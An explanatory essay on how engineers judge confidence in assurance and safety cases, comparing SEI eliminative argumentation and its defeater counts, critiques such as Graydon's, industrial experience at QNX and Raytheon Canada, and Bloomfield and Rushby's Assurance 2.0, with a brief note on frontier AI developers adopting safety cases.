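# Confidence in assurance cases: eliminative argumentation, defeaters and Assurance 2.0

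## What an assurance case is and how it can be doubted

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property. The property can be security or reliability, but it is most often safety, and the argument is then called a safety case. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and the practice has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026).

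That record is the main reason developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have adopted safety cases. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include them in their safety frameworks. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a safety case as an assessable argument that a model's severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level, which a governance body in the company must approve before general release. Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers mostly use safety cases to defend a finished model at release, whereas the older industries build them from the start of development.

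Readers of an assurance case must decide how much to believe it, and engineers have proposed several ways to do this. Eliminative argumentation, developed at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University, works by listing reasons for doubt and removing them one at a time. Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, requires a logically sound argument that survives a deliberate search for objections. Other methods calculate a probability that the case's claim is true.

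### Claims, evidence and the unstated rule

*Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012), the SEI report that set out the first of these methods, begins with a diagram of a small assurance case. The top claim, which the whole case is meant to establish, is that the system is safe. The two subclaims below it are that the developers have eliminated hazard A and that they have eliminated hazard B. Two items of evidence support the subclaim about A, and one supports the subclaim about B. The evidence could be test results or the minutes of a design review, for example. Each line in the diagram connects a claim to its support and can be read as "because".

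Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, also lists claim, evidence and structured argument as the three elements, and considers the argument the new part. Older guidelines mostly specify the evidence a developer must produce. DO-178C, the guideline for software on commercial aircraft, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software but doesn't explicitly explain why meeting them is enough. In an assurance case, the developer has to provide that explanation.

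Even so, part of the account can go missing. Nothing in the SEI's diagram explains why eliminating two hazards should make a system safe. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. The developers have eliminated hazard A.
2. They have eliminated hazard B.
3. A and B are all the hazards there are.
4. A system with no remaining hazards is safe.
5. So the system is safe.

Lines 3 and 4 do not appear in the diagram. Line 4 is close to a definition, but line 3 is a substantial statement about the world. It is probably harder to support than either of the subclaims above it, and the case contains no evidence for it.

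The gap is common. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein found it in a case about a medical device's keypad, which they discuss in their short 2013 paper *Eliminative Induction*. The case dealt with three ways in which the keypad could cause a wrong entry: a user presses two keys at once, a user misreads an ambiguous marking, or one press registers twice. Its conclusion that the designers had the keypad's errors under control relied on an unstated rule that dealing with all the *identified* errors is enough. That rule fails if the designers overlooked one. Rushby gives a similar example from aviation, in which an engineer argues that a component is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between the two, and so assumes that the aircraft has no other mode of operation. Rushby argues that such an assumption differs little from an ordinary subclaim, because the top claim depends on both being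 true.

### What "confident" can mean

Someone who asks "how confident are you that the system is safe?" may want a probability. Bloomfield and Bishop, whose work Goodenough and colleagues review, understand confidence as the likelihood that the claim is true, and doubt as the remaining probability. The question can also be about justification, meaning how good the reasons are for believing the claim, or about known doubts, meaning how many specific objections people have raised and how many are still open.

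The three can change independently. An engineer might reasonably put the probability that a new model of pump is safe at 95% before opening the safety case, because its forty predecessors ran for years without hurting anybody. If the tests cited in the case then turn out to come from a different pump, the case justifies almost nothing, though the engineer's 95% may hardly change. A reviewer who thinks of five new ways the pump could fail adds five open doubts without making the pump any worse. Once the engineers have answered all five, the reviewer has more reason to trust the pump than before.

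Goodenough and colleagues hold that the argument and its evidence justify the *claim*, but that justification for *believing* the claim comes from looking for reasons to doubt it and eliminating them. They therefore measure confidence by counting eliminated doubts, and they regard the result as having little or nothing to do with the probability that the claim is true. A reader who thinks that strong evidence justifies belief whether or not anyone looked for objections will reject this view of justification, and much of the later disagreement between the methods goes back to it.

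### Why a case rarely proves its claim

A proof of safety would have to cover every circumstance the system will meet and everything in it that could fail. Rushby points out that both are potentially infinite, while engineers have only a finite budget to explore them. Most steps in an assurance case are therefore inductive rather than deductive, meaning that the premises strongly support the conclusion but could all be true even if the conclusion is false.

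The philosopher John Pollock worked out what follows for anyone who reasons inductively. In Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning*, an observer who has seen only white swans concludes that all swans are white, then travels to Australia and sees a black one. The conclusion has to go, although every earlier observation still stands. Reasoning of this kind is called defeasible, and a piece of information that forces such a retreat is a defeater. Goodenough and colleagues write a defeasible step in this form:

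if E, then (usually) C, unless R, S, T, …

E is the evidence, C is the claim, and R, S and T are possible defeaters. The list ends in dots because nobody can complete it. A system's surroundings change, and people use the system in ways its designers did not foresee.

Writing the missing premises into the argument, as in the five lines above, makes the conclusion follow deductively. But the doubt about the step from two hazards to safety becomes doubt about whether line 3 is true. *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments* (Prakken, 2010) describes these as two traditions in the study of argument. One puts the uncertainty in the premises and keeps the reasoning strict, and the other starts from solid premises and accepts risky rules of inference. Prakken's framework allows both. For an assurance case, the choice affects where a reviewer should look for problems but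 has little effect on how much doubt there is.

### Three kinds of defeater

The standard example comes from *The Uses of Argument* (1958) by Stephen Toulmin, a British philosopher who thought that formal logic gave a poor picture of everyday argument. Someone asserts that Harry is a British subject. A challenger may ask "What have you got to go on?", and the speaker answers with the fact that Harry was born in Bermuda. If the challenger then asks "How do you get there?", another fact will not answer the question. The speaker needs a general rule that justifies the step from that fact to the claim, such as that people born in Bermuda are British subjects. Toulmin called this rule the warrant and observed that speakers usually leave it implicit, as happened with the rule about hazards.

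Goodenough and colleagues adapt the example to "Harry was born in Bermuda, so Harry is a British citizen" and attack it from three sides.

- A rebutting defeater attacks the claim. Harry renounced his British citizenship. If that is true, the claim is false, wherever he was born.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. Harry was really born in London. The premise is then false and the argument has lost its footing, though Harry may well be British.
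- An undercutting defeater attacks the rule that leads from evidence to claim. Both of Harry's parents were aliens when he was born, living in Bermuda without being legally settled there. Birth in Bermuda does not by itself make such a child a citizen.

The undercutting defeater removes Harry's birthplace as a reason for believing that he is British. It is the easiest defeater to misread, because it sounds like a reason to think that he is not British. Harry could have moved to the United Kingdom, lived there long enough to apply for citizenship, and obtained it. He would then be a citizen even though his parents were aliens, but his birthplace would still be no reason to believe it. Pollock makes the same point with an ornithologist named Herbert, who reports that not all swans are white. If a reliable acquaintance warns that Herbert is incompetent, there is no longer a reason to believe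 his report, though he may still be right by accident.

The distinction between the three kinds developed over half a century. Toulmin grouped all conditions of exception under one heading, including both that Harry's parents were aliens and that Harry had become a naturalised American. Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, finds nothing in Toulmin's book like Pollock's distinction between rebutting and undercutting. Prakken added attacks on premises, which he called undermining, taking the idea from earlier work by Gerard Vreeswijk.

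The SEI also narrowed Pollock's definition of a rebutting defeater. Pollock included any reason to deny the conclusion, even a fallible one such as an expert's word. Goodenough and colleagues reserve the term for conditions under which the claim is certainly false. An experienced inspector's opinion that a plant is unsafe would therefore be a rebutting defeater under Pollock's definition but not the SEI's, although any sensible reviewer would still list it as a doubt.

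Rushby calls Toulmin's influence on assurance cases unfortunate. Toulmin was concerned with fields such as ethics and aesthetics, where people may not agree even on the premises, and he gave up the separation between an argument's form and its subject matter that makes logic useful. Rushby would keep classical logic, adjusting it only to allow inductive steps. He objects to Toulmin's account of what makes an argument good, so someone who agrees with Rushby can still search for defeaters, as Assurance 2.0 does.

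In the assurance case with two hazards, the three kinds of defeater call for different repairs. If the system injures an operator during trials, that rebuts the claim that it is safe, and the developers must change the system or claim less for it. If the test results for hazard A come from an earlier version of the software, that undermines the evidence, and somebody must rerun the tests. An unidentified hazard C undercuts the step from "A and B are gone" to "the system is safe". The system might still be safe, perhaps because a guard fitted for another purpose contains C, but until somebody shows this, the case gives no adequate reason to believe it.

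### How practitioners gain confidence

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who write and review such cases for real industrial systems, out of 29 they had invited from their own professional networks. The interviewees had an average of 16 years of experience in assurance. Nine had worked on cases for the car industry and six on cases for defence. One interviewer asked everyone the same questions and followed up on other topics as they arose. Two analysts labelled the transcripts independently, agreeing on 57% of the detailed labels before they compared their work and on 97% afterwards.

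All 19 participants relied on review, by colleagues or by independent reviewers, but only five described reviewers who check, at each step of the argument, whether the premises support the conclusion. Lighter forms of review cover only spelling, notation and style. One participant thought that the profession trusts peer review too much. Twelve participants had also used defeaters, and nine had used checklists, many of them drawn from published standards.

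Another recalled that when a team first set out to doubt its own safety cases, it found about 25 problems that the earlier cases had missed, roughly a dozen of them hard to fix. This is one person's recollection, with no comparison against what another round of ordinary review would have found, but it is the most concrete evidence in the study that looking for defeaters reveals new problems. Users of defeaters also complained that they did not know when to stop looking, whereas other hazard analyses have criteria for when they are finished. They disagreed about whether to leave answered defeaters in the final document, where an outsider might mistake them for weaknesses. And since an author can reword many ordinary claims as defeaters, a case can collect a long list of defeated doubts that nobody seriously held.

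The figure of 12 of 19 may be too high for the profession as a whole. Diemert had already published on the use of eliminative argumentation in practice, and a sample from the researchers' own contacts could easily overrepresent people who use it. Diemert and colleagues rule out statistical conclusions about practitioners in general. The open questions could also produce undercounts, because participants may use checklists without mentioning them.

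The participants made very little use of numbers in this work. Thirteen of the 19 knew of methods for calculating confidence but had never applied one to a real system, and two had done so. Thirteen had a negative opinion of such methods and one had a positive opinion. The critics doubted that the methods give trustworthy results, and some thought a number with no basis was worse than no number, because managers who were used to trusting figures elsewhere in engineering would trust this one too. One participant imagined telling a regulator that the team was 86% confident that its system would do no harm, and then having to prove the 86%. Others did not know how to turn their knowledge of a process into a number. The methods can also take considerable work. One published method needs four inputs for every item at the bottom of the argument and three more for every claim above, and a large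 industrial case can have around 500 nodes.

These opinions reflect the methods' reputation more than their performance. None of the thirteen critics had used the methods on a real system, though eleven knew them. Of the two participants who had used them, one was the study's only supporter. That participant had found that experts judge more easily when they start from a given probability, even an arbitrary one, and correct it. The other's opinion was too unclear to classify.

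Fourteen participants had used the results of confidence assessments, numerical or not, to communicate with managers and other stakeholders. Only six had used them to support a decision to deploy the system.

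## Eliminative argumentation: confidence from eliminated doubts

Eliminative argumentation applies eliminative induction, a principle from the philosophy of science: evidence raises confidence in a claim only by eliminating a reason to doubt it. For Goodenough and colleagues, a successful test is therefore useful only when someone can name the doubt it removes.

The principle goes back to Francis Bacon, who in 1620 proposed a method for deriving laws of nature from observations. Graydon (2016) recounts in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* that Bacon had little respect for arguments that merely list favourable cases. Bacon thought support for a rule grows with the number of relevant circumstances in which it has held, and that a single counterexample refutes it.

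The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen later turned this into a formal system. One of Cohen's examples is Karl von Frisch's research into whether bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch put a transparent source of sugar on blue cardboard and watched whether the bees returned to it. Returning bees might have been following a smell or a shape, and repeating the test a thousand times would not have ruled out either explanation, so von Frisch varied the smell and shape as well.

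The SEI researchers replaced Cohen's experimental conditions with three kinds of defeaters. Rebutting defeaters attack the claim, undermining defeaters attack the evidence, and undercutting defeaters attack the inference. If an analyst has identified n defeaters and eliminated i of them, confidence in the claim is i|n, read "i out of n". The researchers call this a Baconian probability. A score of 0|n means that the analyst has eliminated none of the defeaters, but the claim may still be true. A score of n|n means that the analyst has eliminated all of them, though someone may later identify another.

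### Scoring a single test

In a 2012 report, Goodenough and colleagues apply this to a program with four basic blocks, which are stretches of code with one way in and one way out. The claim is that no block contains an "egregious" error, meaning one that makes every run of the block fail. A single test runs blocks 1, 2 and 4 successfully, which eliminates three of the four possible counterexamples and raises confidence from 0|4 to 3|4.

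The test seems to add much less confidence when confidence is measured as a probability. Suppose that one block in a thousand contains such an error. The probability that all four blocks are free of them is 0.999⁴, or about 0.996, before the test, and the test raises it only to 0.999. Goodenough and colleagues think their score better explains why the test should increase confidence. But the rise in probability is small because errors are assumed to be rare. If half of all blocks contained one, the same test would raise the probability from about 6% to 50%. The Baconian score is 3|4 in both cases, because it doesn't depend on how likely each error was beforehand.

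The analyst must also doubt the test itself. Its verdict of "success" could be wrong, the testers could have run an old version of the program, or the record of which blocks ran could be inaccurate. In the report's example, nobody has eliminated these three doubts. A further doubt, about the inference from the test to the claim, is eliminated because the inference is true by definition. The claim has eight defeaters in total, four of them eliminated, so it scores 4|8.

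Scores combine in the same way further up an argument. If two subclaims score i|m and j|n, and the inference that joins them has p defeaters of its own, k of which have been eliminated, the parent claim scores (i + j + k)|(m + n + p). This holds only if the subclaims share no defeaters, because the analyst counts a shared defeater once.

### The keypad example

The 2013 paper by Goodenough and colleagues applies the method to the claim that the markings on the medical device's keypad are unambiguous. An ambiguous marking found by experts reviewing the design would refute this claim, and so would user errors caused by misreading a marking. The developers have evidence against both, since a design review found no ambiguities and the logs of user trials show no errors.

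The original assurance case stops there. The paper continues the argument in a confidence map, which is a diagram of claims, evidence, inference rules and defeaters. The map records how each item of evidence could mislead.

| Evidence | Reason for doubt | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | The reviewers examined a design that is not the current one | Undermining | Eliminated |
| Design review | The review process was deficient | Undercutting | Eliminated |
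| User logs | The logs are inaccurate | Undermining | Eliminated |
| User logs | There were too few trials to meet every situation that would expose an ambiguity | Undercutting | Eliminated |
| User logs | The users were not typical | Undercutting | Open |
| User logs | The conditions of use were not typical | Undercutting | Open |

The map contains eight defeaters, the six in the table and the two possible discoveries above them. Only the six count towards the score, because they spell out the two discoveries in more detail. If the reviewers had the right design, followed a sound process and found no ambiguity, there is no remaining reason to worry that a review would find one, so counting that worry separately would count the same doubt twice.

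Four of the six doubts are eliminated, so confidence in the claim is 4|6. The two that remain are the residual doubt, and the developers can use them to decide what to do next. For example, if all the trial users were engineers at the manufacturer, their clean record would be weak evidence about nurses, so the developers could run new trials with nurses.

The score omits some of the detail in the map. The map justifies only one of the four eliminations, on the grounds that the reviewers followed accepted practice for reviewing user interface designs. The other three depend on the analysts' judgement that no further justification is needed. Both open doubts concern the user logs, so if the two kinds of evidence are scored separately, the design review gets 2|2 and the logs get 2|4. A reader who trusts expert review could consider the claim settled, while one who thinks that only real users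 reveal ambiguities would not. In 2013 the researchers were still studying how to combine independent lines of evidence.

### Reading the score and knowing when to stop

Simplifying the 2|4 for the user logs to 1|2 would describe a different situation, in which the analyst had found two doubts and one was still open. Writing it as 0.5 loses even more, because the decimal does not show how many doubts the analyst considered and looks like a 50% probability that the markings are unambiguous, which nobody has estimated.

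Scores from different arguments are not comparable either. In the program with four blocks, execution can follow only two paths. If an analyst argues that neither path contains an egregious error, the same successful test eliminates one doubt out of two, giving a score of 1|2 instead of the 3|4 obtained by counting blocks. Goodenough and colleagues point out that one source of doubt remains either way.

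Some doubts turn out to be justified. If a system sometimes fails at low temperatures, the developers can repair it or narrow the claim, for instance by telling users not to operate it below freezing. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, adds that the developers may be able to show that the reported failure was not a failure, or they can accept reduced confidence.

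An analyst can always raise another doubt, and Goodenough and colleagues admit that this disturbs most people who are new to the method. Their rule is to stop when a claim or defeater is so obvious that no further doubt is credible. The 2015 SEI report that gave the method its present name, *Eliminative Argumentation*, has two symbols for this, which Graydon describes. One marks an inference that is true by definition. The other means "assumed OK", and analysts use it where a new doubt seems unproductive. A hurried team can still assume too much, but a reviewer can see from the symbol where to object. Some practitioners told Diemert, Shortt and Weber that they wanted a firm stopping criterion, which the symbol doesn't provide.

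### Evidence that is valid but insufficient

The 2015 report also applies the method to statistical claims. In one example, the claim is that a system is acceptably reliable, meaning that the probability of it failing when called on is below 0.001, with 99% statistical certainty. Although the claim includes a probability, confidence in the claim is still a count of doubts. Part of the support is a run of 4,603 randomly chosen tests without a failure. That many tests are needed because a system that failed once in a thousand uses would pass them all with probability 0.999⁴⁶⁰³, or about 1%.

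Once the developers have completed the required tests, further successes do not increase Baconian confidence. Goodenough and colleagues say that if a claim needs 15,000 successful tests, 30,000 would give no more confidence than 15,000. A developer who wants credit for the extra tests has to make a stronger claim.

The other line of support is static analysis, in which a program searches the code for errors without running it. Goodenough lists four ways in which a clean result could be wrong:

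- The tool cannot detect some of the errors.
- Someone used the tool incorrectly.
- A person checking the tool's warnings dismissed a real error.
- Some of the code was never analysed.

Even if the developers eliminate all four, the system may still be unreliable, because static analysis cannot find every timing error and cannot detect a mistake in the specification. Goodenough uses the example to separate two meanings of "strong" evidence: that it is trustworthy, and that it goes a long way towards establishing the claim. A flawless static analysis is strong only in the first sense. The Software Engineering Institute's *Perfect Argument — Imperfect World* (2015) also applies the method to mathematical proofs, with doubts about the claim, the evidence and the inference.

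### Graydon's objection to counting

Graydon, a researcher at NASA, accepts that searching for doubts is a form of Bacon's induction, but he objects to the score, i|n. Cohen used the same notation to mean something else.

In Cohen's system, each field of research has a list of circumstances that have refuted hypotheses, with the most dangerous first. Researchers build a series of tests from the list. The first test varies the first circumstance, the second varies the first two together, and so on. A hypothesis that passes the fifth test has therefore withstood everything in the four before it. Its grade, Cohen's i, is the position of the last test it passed. For similar hypotheses that face the same series, a grade of 5 indicates better support than a grade of 4, though nobody can say how much better. The grades are ordinal, so adding them makes no sense.

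The SEI's i is the number of defeaters eliminated, regardless of order. Under Cohen's rule, the keypad's grade would depend on how the analysts ranked the six doubts. If the two open doubts came last, the grade would be 4|6. If one of them, "the users were not typical", came first, the grade would be 0|6, because the claim would not have passed the first test.

Cohen had considered and rejected a simple count, partly because some circumstances matter more than others. Mating, for instance, probably affects a bird's plumage more than temperature does. In Graydon's software example, someone might doubt a set of test results because the testers ran the wrong version of the program, or because random memory errors corrupted the report while somebody was typing it. The second reason is almost absurd, yet each counts as one defeater.

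Suppose an analyst adds the doubt about memory errors to the map and eliminates it by comparing two copies of the review report. The keypad's score goes from 4|6 to 5|7, but the developers know no more than before about the users or the conditions of use.

The SEI researchers anticipated part of this. They conceded that eliminating the more important of two defeaters should give more confidence than eliminating the other, and that both cases score 1|2. They replied that developers wouldn't pad a case with trivial defeaters, just as they wouldn't pad it with trivial hazards. Graydon answers that two honest analysts can still divide the same uncertainty into different numbers of defeaters.

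The researchers' better reply is that the denominator matters little. Goodenough and colleagues advise readers to look at the residual doubts, and the padded example has two of these both before and after padding. This deals with padding, but the number of residual doubts also depends on how the analyst words them. Someone could split "the users were not typical" into separate doubts about their age, training and eyesight, which would give the keypad four open doubts instead of two. The list of open doubts, unlike their number, is still useful to anyone deciding what to test next.

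Duan and colleagues, whose 2016 proposal Graydon reviews, read the same notation in the opposite way. They take 8|10 to express more confidence than 4|5 because the analysts found and eliminated more doubts. By the SEI's advice, 8|10 is arguably worse because it leaves two doubts open instead of one.

Graydon does not rule out that a count could be useful, but someone would have to show that its benefits outweigh the harm done when a weaker argument gets the higher score. In 2016 he knew of no study that had tried. He recommends giving the count a different name. In an earlier paper led by Richard Hawkins, Graydon and his co-authors described a method that uses no score. It lists the doubts about each step of an argument and explains why the remaining ones are acceptable.

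### Use in industry

The main practical argument for the method is that it counteracts confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) cites the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The investigators found that everyone involved in its safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years, and that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise.

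BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for cars and other safety-critical products, prepared six assurance cases for the system between 2010 and 2016, all of which satisfied the auditors. For its 2018 certification, the company adopted eliminative argumentation by adding defeaters to its usual notation. The company's published account, *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019), reports that this uncovered more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed. The company fixed some at once. For the others, it submitted thirteen requests to its certification body, each of which described a departure from the standard and a plan to correct it.

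Hobbs attributes much of this to asking a different question. QNX requires programmers to publish the results of a static analysis whenever they submit code for review. Programmers had always said yes when asked whether they followed this process, and spot checks supported this. But when they were asked whether they could think of a time when someone had not followed it, some said that colleagues did not always republish the results after revising the code. This had worried them for some time, but it had never seemed serious enough to report. Similar questions showed that the company did not always send customers its list of safety-related bugs on schedule, and that its tests with artificial faults did not fully represent the random errors that occur in real use.

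This is a company's description of its own work, and it has no control group. Hobbs acknowledges that ordinary audits could have found the twenty-odd problems he describes, though six rounds of certification had not. He does not say how many could have hurt anyone. The figures resemble those that one anonymous practitioner gave Diemert, Shortt and Weber. Both accounts may describe the same events, so they should not count as two independent successes.

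QNX did not calculate a Baconian score. It also stopped preparing the separate probabilistic model it had used to convince its own safety engineers, which saved a good deal of work.

Diemert and colleagues don't use the score either, although they include Goodenough and Weinstock, two of its inventors. They rate confidence as unknown, low, moderate or high, and write an explicit rule for each step about which evidence justifies which rating. Their example draws on experience with a safety case that Raytheon Canada developed for the country's air traffic control system. Controllers give each aircraft an identifying code. If two aircraft in the same airspace have the same code, the software could show one aircraft's altitude next to the other.

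One defeater is that an aircraft arrives from a neighbouring airspace with a code already in use. The developers answer that the system will detect the duplicate and that controllers will resolve it in time. Software tests, simulations and past operating data support the claim about detection. But the simulations may have covered too few situations. The developers based them on real operations, which by the rule for this step justifies only low confidence. An analysis showing that they cover the known hazardous scenarios would raise it to high, but it is not yet available. The low rating also limits confidence in the claims above it, so the developers cannot yet dismiss the original defeater with high confidence.

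The argument therefore records how confident the developers are now and what evidence would change that. Because each rule ranks combinations of evidence for a single step, it is closer to Cohen's ordinal grades than the SEI's count is. Engineers still have to choose the ratings by judgement, and the paper does not specify how much residual doubt a "high" rating allows.

In *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Diemert (2026) develops this into a full method called Certus. Assessors describe their belief in ordinary phrases such as "very high", and a small programming language specifies how belief passes from evidence and defeaters to the top claim. The assessment can change as new data arrives from a system in operation. Diemert tested Certus in a case study of a prototype medical device. He has used eliminative argumentation in industrial projects for eight years and works for Critical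 Systems Labs, which sells software for managing assurance cases. He discloses this interest and has released the code for Certus under an open-source licence.

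## How Assurance 2.0 judges an argument

In the main assessment of Assurance 2.0, an argument either justifies its top claim or leaves it unsupported. An argument gets no credit for partial progress, whereas eliminative argumentation lets an assessor report that, for example, four of six doubts have been eliminated. Only an argument that passes goes on to an optional estimate of probability. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that for an argument to pass, its justification must be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would overturn it.

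### The stopped clock

*The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) explains the standard with an example from Bertrand Russell. Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and concludes that it is two o'clock. She is right, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Although she has a reason for her belief, most people would hesitate to say that she knows the time, because she is right only by coincidence.

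An engineer can be right about a system in the same way, for instance by trusting test results from a different version of the software. Rushby argues that Alice's justification is too weak. A reviewer would criticise an assurance case that never considered whether the clock worked. "The clock has stopped" is a defeater, and a belief is indefeasibly justified only if no defeaters remain. Rushby offers this as a test of justification rather than truth, which only an omniscient being could check.

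The wording of the test has changed. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), the manifesto for their method, required assessors to be so sure they had dealt with every objection that no new information would change their evaluation, or at least none they could imagine. The January 2021 version requires that they deal with every doubt they have identified and that no remaining credible doubt would change the conclusion. The later wording is easier to meet, because almost anyone can imagine some freak event that would make a system unsafe. It also explicitly allows known doubts to remain, provided someone has examined them and made a conscious decision about them.

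Under either wording, the verdict depends on which doubts the assessors can think of and which they consider credible, so a hazard that nobody has imagined will not affect it. Rushby replies that engineers can make this problem something a reviewer can examine. They must claim explicitly that they have found all the hazards, then support the claim with evidence about which hazard analysis method they used, how diligently they applied it and how well it has worked before. Rushby insists that this is not a trick, because if an argument is allowed to have gaps, nobody has to show how large they are.

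The reply makes the problem easier to manage but doesn't remove it. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby concede in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (2024) that a judgement of indefeasibility may rest on hazard analysis, which nobody can declare perfect. Even a careful analysis can miss a hazard, so a case judged "indefeasible" can still turn out to be wrong.

Developers and assessors are also meant to use indefeasibility to decide when to stop looking for doubts. It is not obviously a firmer test than the SEI's rule of stopping when no further doubt is credible, since both depend on what people find credible.

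### Deductive steps and sideclaims

The assessment itself, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, describe it, begins with the logic of the argument. They allow only five kinds of step, which they call blocks:

- Concretion makes a general claim precise, for example by defining what "safe" means for this system.
- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another, such as a design and the software built from it.
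- Decomposition divides a claim into parts, such as one for each component or hazard.
- Calculation computes a claim from its subclaims.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim to the evidence for it.

Each reasoning step must be deductive, meaning that the parent claim must be true if everything supporting it is true. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that if the subclaims only suggest the parent claim, either the step is a fallacy or a subclaim is missing, and that the gap could hide a safety flaw.

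In Assurance 2.0, the SEI's small case, which argues from the elimination of hazards A and B to the safety of the system, becomes a decomposition block with three additions:

- a sideclaim that A and B are all the hazards, and that the argument considers them in combination as well as individually
- evidence for the sideclaim, such as a record of a well-accepted hazard analysis, performed diligently
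- a written justification for the step, such as the principle that a system is safe if its developers have eliminated or adequately controlled every hazard.

The step then has the form:

(sideclaim AND subclaims) IMPLIES parent claim

The sideclaim is logically another subclaim, but Bloomfield and Rushby place it separately so that people will pay attention to it. It also covers combinations, which a plain list of hazards can miss. For example, a vent that prevents overheating might let in water that a seal was supposed to keep out. The system would then be unsafe even though the developers had dealt with each hazard separately.

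Other decompositions need different sideclaims. For a decomposition over components, the sideclaim must establish that the property carries over from the parts to the whole. Rushby points out that showing an aeroplane's wheels, rudder and wings are each safe does not prove that the aeroplane is safe.

Software can check that the blocks fit together under one top claim and end in evidence, declared assumptions or accepted doubts. An argument that passes is logically valid. People must judge whether it is also sound by reading the justification for each step and deciding whether the parent claim follows and the evidence is good enough.

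Evidence normally enters the argument through two claims, one about what somebody measured and another about what the measurement means. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference with a problem from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine section. Because all of these planes had survived, the figures showed that a plane could survive heavy damage to its fuselage, and they suggested that planes with heavy engine damage had not come back. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised putting armour where there were no holes, although the higher figure had seemed to show that the fuselage needed it. Writing the two claims separately makes it easier to notice that a measurement of damage doesn't by itself justify a conclusion about survival.

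### What happens to a defeater

A reviewer can attach a doubt, even one as vague as "I think there is something wrong here", to any part of the argument. The claim it challenges and every claim above it, including the top claim, immediately become unsupported. Somebody must then either dismiss the doubt or refine it into a specific defeater and investigate it in a subcase, a supporting argument of its own.

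| State of the defeater | Effect on the challenged claim | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Not fully investigated | Unsupported | Developers or reviewers complete the subcase |
| Sustained (shown to be true) | Unsupported | Developers change the argument or the system, or accept a residual doubt |
| Refuted (shown to be false) | Assessed as if the defeater were absent | The defeater can stay on record as a comment |

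A sustained defeater does not make the challenged claim false. For example, finding an overlooked hazard C would not by itself show that the system is unsafe. Similarly, a false subclaim leaves its parent claim unsupported but does not prove it false, because "if A, then B" does not imply "if not A, then not B".

Defeaters can also be wrong. Rushby borrows an example in which witnesses see someone who looks just like Tom Grabit steal a library book. Tom's mother says that he is away and that his identical twin was in the library. Her statement is a defeater for the belief that Tom is the thief, but her dementia defeats it in turn. Tom has no brother, and he did steal the book.

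Assurance 2.0 therefore allows one defeater to challenge another, or part of the other's subcase. The new defeater has to raise a different concern. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that answering "the claim is false" with "it is not false that the claim is true" achieves nothing.

The main example is a newly installed electric light. The positive argument shows that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK, with a sideclaim that nothing else matters. A defeater challenges the sideclaim because parts that work now may soon fail. Its subcase lists the bulb, the switch and the wiring as parts that could be about to fail, and any one of these possibilities would sustain the defeater.

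A second defeater, that the bulb has a long life, is supported by evidence that it is an LED. This refutes the possibility that the bulb will soon wear out. But nobody has investigated the switch or the wiring, so the original defeater is still unresolved. This leaves both the sideclaim and the claim that the light is OK unsupported. The sensible response is to revise the top claim to specify how long the light should keep working, and to extend the argument to cover that period.

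### Accepting the doubts that remain

Developers cannot eliminate every doubt. A system may be able to withstand the failure of one sensor, which past experience suggests is enough, but two could still fail. If the developers want to leave such a doubt in the case, Bloomfield and Rushby require them to show that its risk is below a threshold for concern. The risk combines the likelihood that they are wrong to accept the doubt with the worst consequences if they are. There are four grades:

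- Significant: a single doubt poses a risk above the threshold. The developers must eliminate or mitigate it.
- Minor: a single doubt is below the threshold, but many like it could together exceed it.
- Manageable: the number and combined severity of a class of minor doubts are below the threshold.
- Negligible: many similar doubts are below the threshold even when taken together, because their source is trivial.

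A minor doubt arises, for example, when a static analysis tool cannot decide whether a piece of code is correct, so a person has to review it and may make a mistake. Ten such reviews might be acceptable, but not a hundred. Warnings about programming style could be negligible. At the final assessment, the only doubts left should be negligible ones and minor ones that are manageable as a group.

This addresses one of Graydon's complaints, that the SEI's count gives trivial and serious doubts the same weight. But the grades depend on a threshold that the assessors must choose, and on their estimate of how likely they are to be wrong. An assessor who underestimates a doubt will tend to grade it too low. Accepted doubts have no effect on the assessment of soundness, so wrongly accepting one could let an unsafe system pass.

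### Positive and negative arguments

Assurance 2.0 normally builds a positive argument that the system is safe and uses defeaters to challenge that argument. Bloomfield and Rushby describe eliminative argumentation as the reverse, since it starts from the claim that the system is unsafe and tries to refute every reason why that could be true. If the refutation succeeds, the system is not unsafe, which in classical logic means that it is safe.

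Assurance 2.0 represents an eliminative argument with an exact defeater, which is the precise negation of the claim it challenges. To argue that the light is OK, for instance, an engineer attaches the exact defeater "the light is not OK", lists the faults that would make it true and rules out each one. If the exact defeater is false, the original claim is true. The exact defeater is therefore part of the main argument, whereas an ordinary defeater is closer to a commentary on it.

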